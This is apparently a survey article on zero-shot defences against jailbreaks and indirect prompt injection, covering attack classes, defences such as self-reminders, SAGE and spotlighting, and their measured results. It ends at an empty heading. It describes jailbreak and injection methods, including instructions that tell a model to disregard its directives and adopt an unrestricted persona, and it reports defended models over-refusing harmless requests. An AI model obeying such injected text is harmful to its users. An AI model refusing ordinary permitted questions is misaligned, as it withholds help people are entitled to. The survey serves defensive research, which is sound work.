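# Zero-shot defences against attacks on large language models, and how they are evaluated

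## What is a zero-shot defence, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

A zero-shot defence protects a large language model without training on the attacks it has to stop or using worked examples of them. Some add safety instructions to the model's input. Others ask a model to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful, alter the prompt before it reaches the model, or read a signal that the model already produces as it runs. Several of the best-known methods date from 2023, when users and researchers were finding many ways to make chatbots produce material they had been trained to refuse. The methods appeal most to people who run a language model but cannot retrain it.

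### How a model reads its instructions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An application builds the starting sequence from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any documents, emails or web pages it adds. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the system prompt and the user's input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot separate instructions from input by their data type.

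Databases had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed with parameterised queries. These keep user input separate from the command the database runs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent boundary because they only predict the next token. Developers can mark which part of the text is data, and this helps, but the model processes the marks as text too. He thinks it quite possible that the problem will never be fully fixed.

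Safety training has to work within the same single sequence. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on curated examples of safe behaviour and reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps as widely adopted. The model then refuses many harmful requests, but refusal is a learned tendency that no separate program enforces, and attacks can overcome it. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied nine published attack methods to fifty harmful instructions. An AI agent with no added defence gave harmful help in 34% of cases on average, and in 76% under the most effective method.

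### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt with which the user gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. *SoK*, a separate survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines it formally. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the target model (the model the defence protects) would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) to the model. The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. A judge, which can be a classifier, another model or a person, decides whether it does. In this definition, the judge compares the response with P, not with T(P), which may look nothing like P.

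In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material the model will read instead of addressing the model directly. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's and the candidate's instructions in one sequence, and may follow the candidate's.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm falls on whoever suffers from the output or on the company held responsible for it. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and usually the victim. Many writers confuse the two terms, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection requires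 a developer's trusted prompt to be combined with someone else's untrusted text.

Injection and jailbreaking still overlap somewhat, because a poisoned document can carry a jailbreak. Mia and colleagues therefore record where an attack enters separately from what it aims at. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. The hidden line in the CV would not qualify, since inviting a candidate to interview breaks no safety rule. A defence that screens for harmful content would also find nothing in it to block, so a defence against injection has to check whose instruction the model is following.

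### The main classes of attack

An attacker's options depend first on their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute with them directly. Most of the methods Xu and colleagues catalogue need only black-box access, so they are easy to try against a public chatbot.

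Early jailbreaks relied on personas and fictional framing. The user asked the model to play a character with no rules, or placed the request inside a story, a game or supposed research. These are semantic attacks, in which the harmful aim lies in the prompt's meaning. The prompt is fluent, so there is no odd string for a filter to remove.

An optimised suffix is a string that a program appends to a harmful request. The program swaps tokens in the string and keeps the swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's own gradients to choose the swaps, so it needs white-box access, although a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. The suffix is usually gibberish, which a defender can try to detect.

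Attackers can also use a second language model to write their prompts. In PAIR and TAP, the attacking model drafts a prompt, receives the target's reply and revises the draft, repeatedly if necessary. The prompts read like ordinary prose and vary widely, so blocking a list of known bad phrases is unlikely to stop them.

Encoding attacks put a request in a form that the model can read but its safety training did not cover. The request may be written in a cipher, in a language with little training data, or as a code-completion task, or the sensitive word may be drawn in keyboard characters. Multi-turn attacks spread a harmful request over a conversation. The user starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the harmful one, or splits the request into pieces that look innocent alone, so a check on any single message may not detect the attack.

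An attacker plants a backdoor during training by adding examples to the training data that tie a hidden trigger, such as a rare phrase, to a chosen behaviour. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has an official taxonomy that classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they take place. The trade publication SC Media, reporting on an earlier edition, mentioned past research in which poisoning 0.1% of a dataset was enough for targeted manipulation. A filter on prompts or answers cannot remove a backdoor from the weights, and at best catches the trigger or the resulting output. A defence that uses the compromised model to check for attacks is unreliable because the backdoor may also affect the check.

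Mia and colleagues' taxonomy, which covers work up to August 2026, contains 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences. Xu and colleagues attribute the imbalance between attacks and defences partly to the fact that an attacker needs only one route that works, while a defender has to cover all of them, including routes nobody has tried yet. A defence that needs no examples is attractive mainly because it could cover those untried routes.

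### What "zero-shot" means

The term "zero-shot" comes from machine learning, where it first described the recognition of categories that were absent from the training data. For example, a system trained to recognise horses might identify a zebra from its description as a striped horse, even if the training data included no photographs of zebras. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Schiele and Akata, 2017) states that the training and test classes must not overlap.

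They also found that researchers often broke their own rule. Many systems extracted image features with a network that had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one standard benchmark, 7 of the 12 supposedly unseen classes, including zebra, were among the ImageNet categories this network had learned. Every method they examined was more accurate on the overlapping classes. They argued that tuning a method's settings on the test classes also breaks the rule.

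*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, instead uses "shots" to mean the number of demonstrations in the prompt. A few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100 solved examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in plain language. None of the three settings changes the model's weights. The paper notes in a footnote that "zero-shot" was already ambiguous, because some people used it for any method without weight updates, even one that put examples in the prompt. The paper also leaves open whether the model learns a task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training, which determines whether a result counts as zero-shot under the older definition.

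Research on defences inherited both meanings. Someone who calls a defence zero-shot may be making any of four claims:

- Nobody updated any model's weights to build it.
- Its prompt contains no examples of attacks.
- Nobody used attacks to set its threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt.
- Nothing in its making involved the type of attack in the test.

A defence can meet one of these claims and fail another. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a defence to rescale a few of the model's attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text). One version was trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreak templates or optimised strings. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, against 96.58% for a version also trained on human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes. The narrower version therefore fails the first claim but comes close to meeting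 the fourth, since the disguises were new to it even if the harmful subject matter was not.

A developer can set a detector's threshold using only harmless prompts, for instance by choosing the score that only 5% of them exceed, but the threshold can depend heavily on which harmless prompts the developer chooses. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that after a detector called MTK was calibrated on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, its false-alarm rate stayed near 5% on other prompts from that collection but rose on prompts from real users. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate back towards 5%, and the detector then caught some families of attack much less reliably than others.

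The fourth claim is the hardest to check. When a defence works by asking a commercial model a question, outsiders generally do not know what the model was trained on, and its developer may well have included the jailbreaks used in the test. Designers can also build a defence around the examples later used to test it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a prompt-injection detector that scored a perfect 1.000 on its original synthetic benchmark, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The detector scored 0.000 on fifty documents that had played no part in designing any of the paper's detectors.

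Papers now use "zero-shot" in different ways. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) introduced "a simple zero-shot defense" that asks a model whether a text is harmful, with no fine-tuning, examples or numerical threshold. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call their injection detector "zero-shot after the fine tuning of the encoder". The encoder, which turns text into numbers for comparison, was fine-tuned on pairs of clean and injected prompts from the same five attack categories as the test, so this is a trained detector in the ordinary sense.

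Other papers use "zero-shot" in still different senses. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a system that can enforce a new written policy without retraining. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) uses it for a ready-made detector run on a new dataset. That detector comes from *PIShield* (2025), which lists reliance on labelled training data among its own limitations. On the new dataset, the detector caught 78% of injections and wrongly flagged 48% of clean texts. The false alarm rate ranged from zero on Wikipedia passages to nearly 98% on texts that were themselves written as instructions, which suggests that it was detecting instructions of any kind.

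In the strict sense, a zero-shot defence uses neither training nor worked examples of the attacks. "Training-free" is a better name for the weaker property of leaving all model weights unchanged. A training-free defence can still use attack examples in the prompt or a threshold tuned on data. Phute and colleagues' method is both zero-shot and training-free. Sekar and colleagues' detector is not training-free, so it is not zero-shot either.

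### Where a defence can act

Xu and colleagues sort defences into five groups by where they intervene, and the table uses the same groups. Most of the drawbacks it lists come from Mia and colleagues, who studied agents, which are systems in which a model also plans, stores memories and operates software tools.

| Place | What the defence does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment (fine-tuning) | Developers retrain the model to resist attacks | Needs the weights, suitable data and computing power |
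| Before generation, on the input | A classifier or rule screens the prompt, or a program alters it | Misses instructions that arrive later through documents, memory or tools |
| Before generation, in the system prompt | Added text tells the model how to treat harmful requests | Depends on the model following that text |
| During generation | Software watches the model's internal activity or steers its choice of tokens | Needs access to the internals and may not carry over to another model |
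| After generation | A classifier, rule or second model blocks or rewrites the answer | Comes too late to undo a tool call or a stored memory |

A guard is any component that screens requests or answers and can block them, whether it is a trained classifier or a general-purpose model asked a single question. Zero-shot defences occur in every row except the first, but fine-tuning is the largest group in Xu and colleagues' comparison, with seven of the twenty defences. After training, fine-tuning adds little overhead per query, and the protection is part of the model itself.

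Many organisations cannot retrain a model to defend it. Customers who use a model only through a paid API cannot change its weights. Jaiswal and colleagues are concerned with universities, small companies and owners of edge devices, who download open models of one to seven billion parameters but lack the computing power and expertise to keep retraining them. Retraining also slows changes of policy. Suleymanov and colleagues imagine a health company that wants to allow general wellness advice while still refusing diagnoses. A fine-tuned guard would need new data and another round of training to follow the new policy, whereas a guard whose rules are in its prompt would need only an edited prompt.

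Trained guards also depend on the attacks their makers knew about. *Beyond Pattern Matching* found three mechanisms, alone or combined, in every widely used injection-detection tool it examined: handwritten patterns for known attacks, classifiers trained on labelled injections, and lookups in a store of past malicious prompts. All three depend on someone having seen a similar attack before, so a guard may do much worse on unfamiliar prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the guard with the best score on public benchmark prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, handled 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Public test prompts may have leaked into its training data, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since every guard in the comparison did worse on them.

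A zero-shot defence is not necessarily stronger than one based on past attacks. It relies instead on what the model has already learned about harm, or on a general property such as how unusual a string is, and either can fail. Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences that require no retraining, though not all are strictly zero-shot. The defences stopped straightforward attacks but consistently failed against long prompts built around extended reasoning.

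### Attack success and false refusal

Nearly every evaluation uses two rates. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, for which the judge decides the attack worked. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses. Mia and colleagues call this the over-refusal rate and count partial refusals as refusals.

Suppose a tester sends ten prompts to a defended model. Five are disguised harmful requests. The other five are harmless, though one asks how to kill a frozen computer process. The model helps with one of the harmful requests and refuses four, so the attack success rate is 1/5, or 20%. It answers three of the harmless prompts and refuses two, so the false refusal rate is 2/5, or 40%. The two rates are calculated separately, so adding more harmless prompts would not change the attack success rate.

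Suppose that the same model without the defence had helped with two of the five harmful requests and declined none of the harmless ones. The defence has then halved attack success, from 40% to 20%, but it has also made the model decline two harmless requests. Papers often report a "defence success rate" as well, which the surveys calculate differently. Mia and colleagues use the share of harmful requests that the system stops, which is 80% here, while Xu and colleagues use the relative fall in attack success, which is 50%.

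A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score. Two of the sixteen defences that Mia and colleagues tested, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, did this on the XSTest benchmark. With either of two underlying models, they rejected every harmful request and all 250 harmless ones.

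## How do added safety instructions change what a model does?

The simplest zero-shot defences only add text to the target model's prompt. This text influences every token that follows, so a few sentences about safety can make a refusal more likely. An operator can add them even through a paid API. Most of these methods target jailbreaks, but spotlighting instead marks off documents that a model should read without following any instructions in them.

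### A reminder around the user's message

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed the user's message between two short reminders. The first tells the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT" and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats this. The model still answers in a single call. Many jailbreaks put the model into a fictional "mode" with no rules, and the researchers hoped the reminders would create an outer mode of responsible behaviour that weakened the fictional one.

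The researchers collected jailbreak prompts from a public website and kept 58 that worked on undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They combined each with ten harmful instructions to make 580 test prompts. The self-reminder cut attack success from 67.21% to 19.34% on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), from 20.00% to 4.65% on GPT-4 and from 14.17% to 4.97% on Llama-2. The starting figure for ChatGPT is high partly because the researchers discarded the prompts it already resisted.

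On Vicuna, an open model whose developers put little emphasis on safety training, the reminders reduced attack success only from 86.69% to 69.62%. Xie and colleagues had expected this, since a reminder can only help a model that has already learned the relevant values. Using both reminders protected ChatGPT better than using either one alone, and the opening reminder helped more than the closing one.

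To measure how much the defence harmed ordinary performance, they ran ChatGPT on twelve standard language tasks, including translation and summarisation. Most scores barely changed. The largest drop was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%. None of the tasks involves harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the model would wrongly refuse. They also noticed that the defended model added more statements about its responsibility, which could annoy users.

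### Ranking safety above helpfulness

A reminder stresses safety but doesn't specify what the model should do when safety conflicts with the user's wishes. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that this conflict is a main reason jailbreaks work. Models learn to refuse harmful questions asked plainly because safety training includes many of them. Jailbreaks look different, and ordinary training never makes clear whether safety or helpfulness should take priority.

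Their defence, goal prioritisation, adds an instruction before the user's message to rank safety above helpfulness. Two examples follow, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful question with a refusal. The model then writes brief "internal thoughts" about whether answering would break the ranking, followed by its final response. It produces both in one call, and the operator can hide the thoughts.

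The researchers combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. Attack success fell from 66.4% to 3.6% on ChatGPT and from 48.3% to 3.1% on GPT-4. The self-reminder lowered it to 28.1% on ChatGPT. Attack success fell less on the smallest model, Vicuna-7B (from 57.8% to 35.0%), than on the larger Vicuna-33B (from 68.2% to 19.2%). The researchers suggest that stronger models are easier to defend because they follow instructions better, though the same ability exposes them to more kinds of attack.

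Weaker models also lost more of their usefulness. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions scored by how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, ChatGPT's score fell from 97% to 96%, but Llama2-7B's fell from 88% to 74%. On a second set of ordinary questions, Vicuna-7B's score fell from 72.5% to 50.0%.

Goal prioritisation had a lower average attack success rate than the self-reminder on all seven models, which fits the theory of competing goals. However, goal prioritisation also adds examples and a reasoning step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ranking the goals.

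More direct support comes from an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama2-13B on harmful requests paired with opposite rankings of helpfulness and safety. The model learned to comply when helpfulness ranked first and to refuse when safety did. With safety ranked first, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% after more conventional fine-tuning. When the training data contained no jailbreak prompts, the rates were 34.0% and 56.8%. Learning to follow a ranking therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, though about a third still succeeded.

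### Asking for the intention first

Jailbreaks often bury a harmful question in a long and apparently innocent scenario. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, proposed making the model dig the question out before it answers. Their method takes two calls:

1. The operator puts an instruction in front of the user's message, asking the model to identify its essential intention with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The model replies with a statement of that intention.
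2. The operator keeps this exchange in the prompt and adds a second instruction, telling the model to answer the original message while strictly following safety policy.

The first reply is R₁ = M(S, I₁ + U) and the final answer is R₂ = M(S, I₁ + U, R₁, I₂), where M is the model, S the system prompt, U the user's message, and I₁ and I₂ the two instructions. The prompt doesn't spell out the safety policy because the researchers found that doing so raised the cost considerably with little benefit. They rely instead on what the model learned in training.

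The evaluation covered eight models and up to five attacks, including persona prompts, nested fiction and optimised suffixes. Average attack success fell from 79.0% to 2.85% on Vicuna-7B, which had gained little from reminders or rankings. It also fell from 60.0% to 3.73% on DeepSeek-67B and from 3.96% to 0.16% on GPT-3.5. However, for every attack except the persona prompts, a program judged success by looking for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these figures mostly measure how often the model's reply contained such a phrase.

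The second call raised the average time per prompt from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds on Vicuna-7B and from 6.14 to 8.27 seconds on GPT-3.5. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell by at most 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended answers, Llama3-8B's score dropped from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, while Vicuna-13B's rose slightly.

### Recognising an attack without acting on it

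Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, found that models often answer harmful questions even when they can detect them. This challenges the assumption behind intention analysis that a model fails because it has not detected the harmful question. The study used 500 prompts made with ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and hides it in a task such as filling in a table. The researchers asked five models whether each prompt was harmful, and separately sent them the same prompts as ordinary requests.

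| Model | Recognised as harmful | Answered safely | Recognised, but answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% |

Within both the Llama and the Qwen families, the larger model recognised more attacks and had a wider gap. Competing goals would explain this pattern, since a model can detect harm and still give more weight to completing the task. However, all 500 prompts were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100% on recognition.

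Ding and colleagues looked for a cause in the hidden states of three of the models. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes at each token. They recorded the one at the end of each prompt and reduced it to two dimensions. Plain harmful requests and harmless ones formed separate groups. Jailbreak prompts lay closer to the harmless group, and adding an instruction to judge safety moved them towards the harmful group.

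In a second analysis, the researchers deleted tokens one at a time to find the 15 that most affected the output. On Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, those 15 included 33% of the words in the underlying harmful request when the model was judging the prompt, but only 16% when it was answering. Both results fit the idea that a jailbreak draws the model's processing away from the harmful content. But they are correlations, and the researchers say only that the hidden states "may be related" to the gap.

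The SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement) defence has the model judge a request and respond to it in a single call. The operator puts a fixed instruction before the user's message, telling the model to check both for harmful meaning and for harmful content embedded in an innocent-looking task. If either check finds harm, the model should refuse with a specific explanation. Otherwise, it should help. The model does not have to write out its analysis.

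The main test used seven attacks, each applied to 50 harmful requests. SAGE cut average attack success from 74% to 5% on Gemma 2 9B, from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 57% to 1% on Llama 3.1 8B. On DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the average fell from 84% to 0% on four of the attacks. In a check on two attacks, rewording the instruction made almost no difference.

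Removing either half of the instruction, the checks or the rule for acting on them, weakened the defence. On two of the hardest attacks, attack success on Qwen2.5 rose from about 0% to 28% without the checks and to 58% without the rule. This is some of the better evidence that models need help to act on what they detect, although on Llama 3.1 the checks mattered more than the rule.

SAGE lowered the MMLU scores of the three smaller models by one to three points. Scores on school mathematics problems rose or fell by at most three points. Ordinary answers became somewhat less engaging, with Gemma 2's rating falling from 4.79 to 3.90 on a five-point scale.

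### Imagining misuse before answering

Rashid, Dasu and colleagues describe adversarial scenario extrapolation (ASE) in *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*. ASE has three steps, each with its own prompt. The model first lists three ways the user's request could be part of an attack, then writes a defence for each. Finally, it receives the request again and answers it with the earlier steps still in its context. The listed attacks need not match the real one, because the purpose is to make the model cautious in general.

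Rashid and colleagues ran 20,000 jailbreak prompts on four main models, using OpenAI's o3 as the judge. The defence reduced unsafe answers from 62.43% to 3.15% on Llama 3.3 70B, from 79.52% to 5.97% on Gemma 2 27B, from 10.53% to 2.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 6.25% to 0.68% on GPT-4o. Intention analysis did nearly as well on GPT-4o, at 0.96%, but each experiment was run only once because of the cost, so small differences like this one mean little.

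ASE also changed how the models refused. GPT-4o gave a bare one-sentence refusal to 88.27% of the jailbreak prompts without a defence and to 10.89% with ASE. Most of the rest became longer replies that the judge considered safe, a category that includes refusals with an explanation and an offer of other help. The drop in bare refusals therefore does not mean the model became more willing to answer.

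The extra steps take time. A longer version of the paper, *Trust Me, I Can Handle It* (Rashid, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports that for summarisation requests on GPT-4o, they raised the average time from 2.16 to 7.15 seconds and the number of generated tokens from 272 to 695. Merging the first two steps cut the time to 5.02 seconds but raised the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks from 0.68% to 2.85%.

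ASE improved MMLU scores by between one and five points and left summaries almost unchanged. An example in the longer paper shows a drawback that these tests would not detect. When a user asked for a brief answer on which university is the biggest in "the country", GPT-4o with ASE warned of "misinformation, bias, or exploitation", named no university and gave a paragraph of general advice. The researchers count this as a success because the user had not named a country and the undefended model had assumed the United States. GPT-4o would have handled the ambiguity better by briefly asking which country the user meant.

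### Prompts that use examples or known attacks

Some similar defences are not zero-shot because they rely on worked examples. In-context defence (ICD) needs no training, but it puts a harmful request and a refusal before the user's message for the model to imitate. The original version of goal prioritisation also uses examples, so it is not strictly zero-shot. Ding and colleagues tested a zero-shot version with the ranking and the internal thoughts but no examples.

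A prompt can also fail to qualify as zero-shot because of how its wording was chosen. Xie and colleagues improved a self-reminder by testing candidates on 370 jailbreak prompts, asking GPT-4 why some attacks had succeeded and having it revise the text. They kept these prompts separate from the test set, but the finished reminder was still fitted to known attacks. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) goes further by searching automatically for a defensive string that resists attacks. Either final prompt may contain no examples, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it is zero-shot.

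### Results on the same attacks

Ding and colleagues tested several of these methods against the same seven attacks as SAGE. The table averages their results over Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Attack success is the share of answers containing no stock refusal phrase. GPT-4o scored harm from 1 (harmless) to 5 and rated the quality of answers to ordinary questions out of 5.

| Added text | Attack success | Harm score | MMLU | Answer quality |
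|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 3.63 | 72% | 4.61 |
| Self-reminder | 39% | 2.36 | 70% | 4.54 |
| Refusal example (ICD) | 42% | 2.64 | 71% | 4.28 |
| Intention analysis, one call | 38% | 2.26 | 68% | 4.20 |
| Goal prioritisation, no examples | 14% | 1.32 | 54% | 3.97 |
| SAGE | 2% | 1.14 | 70% | 4.42 |

Goal prioritisation comes closest to SAGE on safety, but it reduces general performance by far the most, lowering MMLU scores by 18 points. Ding and colleagues suspect that it leads models to treat harmless questions as harmful. On average, the refusal example protected models no better than a plain reminder, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on school mathematics from 98% to 62%.

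The SAGE paper made this comparison using a one-call version of intention analysis instead of the original two-call version, which may partly explain why intention analysis did poorly. The two safety measures can also give very different results. When DeepSeek R1 had a self-reminder and faced CodeAttack, which presents the request as a coding task, 56% of its answers counted as successful attacks, but the average harm score was 1.00, the lowest possible. Counting refusal phrases can therefore make a defence look much worse than it is when the model responds harmlessly without using one.

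### When the attacker argues back

The main objection to all these methods is that the attacker's text sits in the same context as the defender's, so an attacker can tell the model to ignore the surrounding instructions. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that one-call intention analysis did poorly against complex jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one failure, the attacker told the model to disregard its earlier directives and adopt an unrestricted persona. The safety instruction came before the user's message, so the attacker's instructions came last. In the two-call version, the operator gives another instruction after the attacker's text, which may make the defence harder to override.

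An attack can succeed without openly disputing the safety instruction. On Gemma 2, the self-reminder cut the success rate of AutoDAN, which searches for fluent jailbreak prompts, from 96% to 38%. It barely affected ReNeLLM, whose success rate fell from 100% to 98%, with a harm score that stayed high at 3.72. A general request to be responsible helps little when the model treats the harmful request as a table to complete. SAGE addresses this weakness by checking for harmful content inside an innocent task, and it cut ReNeLLM's success rate on Gemma 2 to 0%.

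Xie and colleagues tried two attacks that told ChatGPT to ignore instructions outside the user's message, and the self-reminder generally still worked. It was much less effective against a multi-step attempt to extract email addresses, in which the attacker wrote a fake ChatGPT reply agreeing to the jailbreak. The self-reminder lowered that attack's success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Rashid and colleagues argue that ASE is harder to override because an attacker cannot remove its reasoning steps. But the attacker's request still appears in the prompt for each step, so it can influence the reasoning. Persistence also helps attackers. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a self-reminder cut the success rate of one retrying attack from 86% to 20% but left a multi-turn attack at 77%.

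The usual reply is that the simplest of these defences add almost no computation. A self-reminder adds a few dozen words to the prompt and needs no extra model call. In timings reported with the intention-analysis experiments, it raised the average time per prompt from 6.14 to 7.21 seconds on GPT-3.5 and reduced it from 16.0 to 14.8 seconds on Llama2-7B, perhaps because refusals are short. Many would-be attackers also make no effort to adapt. Xie and colleagues tested prompts from a website where anyone could copy them, and the reminder stopped most of the attacks that had worked on ChatGPT. This argument is weaker for ASE, which more than triples the response time on GPT-4o.

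## How can an assistant be kept from obeying text it was only meant to read?

An indirect prompt injection can contain an ordinary request, so a model's safety training may give it no reason to refuse. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email about a team lunch moving from Thursday to Friday. The email also contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to create a calendar event called "Teapot". The assistant should create that event if the user asks for it, but not because the instruction appears in a stranger's email.

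*PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injection attacks and defences, divides the defences into prevention and detection. Prevention is meant to keep the model on the user's task despite the injected text, so the user still gets a summary about the lunch. Detection is meant to identify the injected text. When a detector succeeds, the assistant often stops altogether, which keeps the user safe but leaves them without a summary.

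### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting is a family of prevention methods that change how untrusted text looks, so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. The system prompt describes the change and tells the model never to obey anything inside the marked text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three forms at Microsoft:

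- Delimiting puts a symbol such as << before the email and >> after it.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the email begins "The^team^lunch^has^moved".
- Encoding rewrites the whole email in a code such as base64, which turns "Lunch" into "THVuY2g=". The model has to decode the email as it works.

The test used 1,000 generated documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. On question answering, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

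Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5's scores on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most of the same tests. The researchers therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models. These results come from 2023 models.

All three forms assume that an attacker cannot imitate or get around the marking. Delimiting is the weakest, since an attacker who learns the symbols can type them into the email and appear to end the quoted section. Hines and colleagues advise against it. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for every request. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of twenty. The software should also vary where it puts the markers, because an attack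 written without spaces would go unmarked if the software only replaced spaces.

The researchers compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the callers' voices. Engineers moved the tones to separate frequencies, which stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Phone companies solved this by sending control signals over a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for instructions, and spotlighting only makes instructions easier to tell apart from text the model is meant to read.

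### Putting the user's task last

Task repetition, also called the sandwich defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. For example, the assistant reads "Summarise this email", then the email, then "Summarise this email" again. The method relies on the model giving more weight to the instruction it reads last, and does not detect injections.

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested task repetition on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents with 629 attack cases. Repetition lowered the average attack success rate on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 9.18%. Against the strongest of the four attacks, it lowered the rate from 51.03% to 28.93%, while delimiters lowered it only to 43.56%. With repetition, the agent also completed slightly more tasks when there was no attack, 83.51%, up from 80.41% without the defence.

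*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts the techniques attackers use to make a model abandon one instruction for another. Its defences add a "shield prompt" after the untrusted text, followed by the user's original task. In the simplest version, the shield prompt tells the model to ignore all earlier instructions, including the injected one. Another version adds a short invented reply, as if the model had already dealt with the injected instruction.

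The most elaborate version uses the model's own conversation format. The application adds an invented assistant turn, in which the assistant reports an injection and declines to trust any earlier instruction, and then an invented user turn, in which the user confirms the real task. It adds these turns whether or not the text contains an attack. Adding them requires control of the conversation template, so the researchers could not try this version on OpenAI's models.

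The table shows attack success when several injection techniques are combined. The two open models answered questions from retrieved passages. GPT-4o was tested differently, with the injection placed in data supplied with the user's task.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Spotlighting | 56.60% | 100.00% | 68.75% |
| Task repetition | 21.25% | 34.60% | 37.98% |
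| Shield: ignore earlier instructions | 1.35% | 4.10% | 0.00% |
| Shield: invented reply | 0.10% | 0.30% | 7.21% |
| Shield: invented conversation | 0.05% | 0.05% | Not tested |

The defences did not make ordinary answers worse. Llama 3's accuracy on clean passages was 78.05% without a defence and 79.40% with the invented conversation. The invented conversation was less effective against optimised strings. GCG, which automatically searches for suffixes, succeeded 87.01% of the time on undefended Llama 3 and 9.61% of the time against the invented conversation.

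Spotlighting did far worse in Chen and colleagues' tests than in Microsoft's own, even though the models were newer. The attacks were more varied than a request for a keyword. Chen and colleagues say their version used special tokens to mark off the data area, which sounds closer to delimiting than to datamarking or encoding, so their results are weak evidence against those two stronger forms.

### Asking a model to repeat a secret

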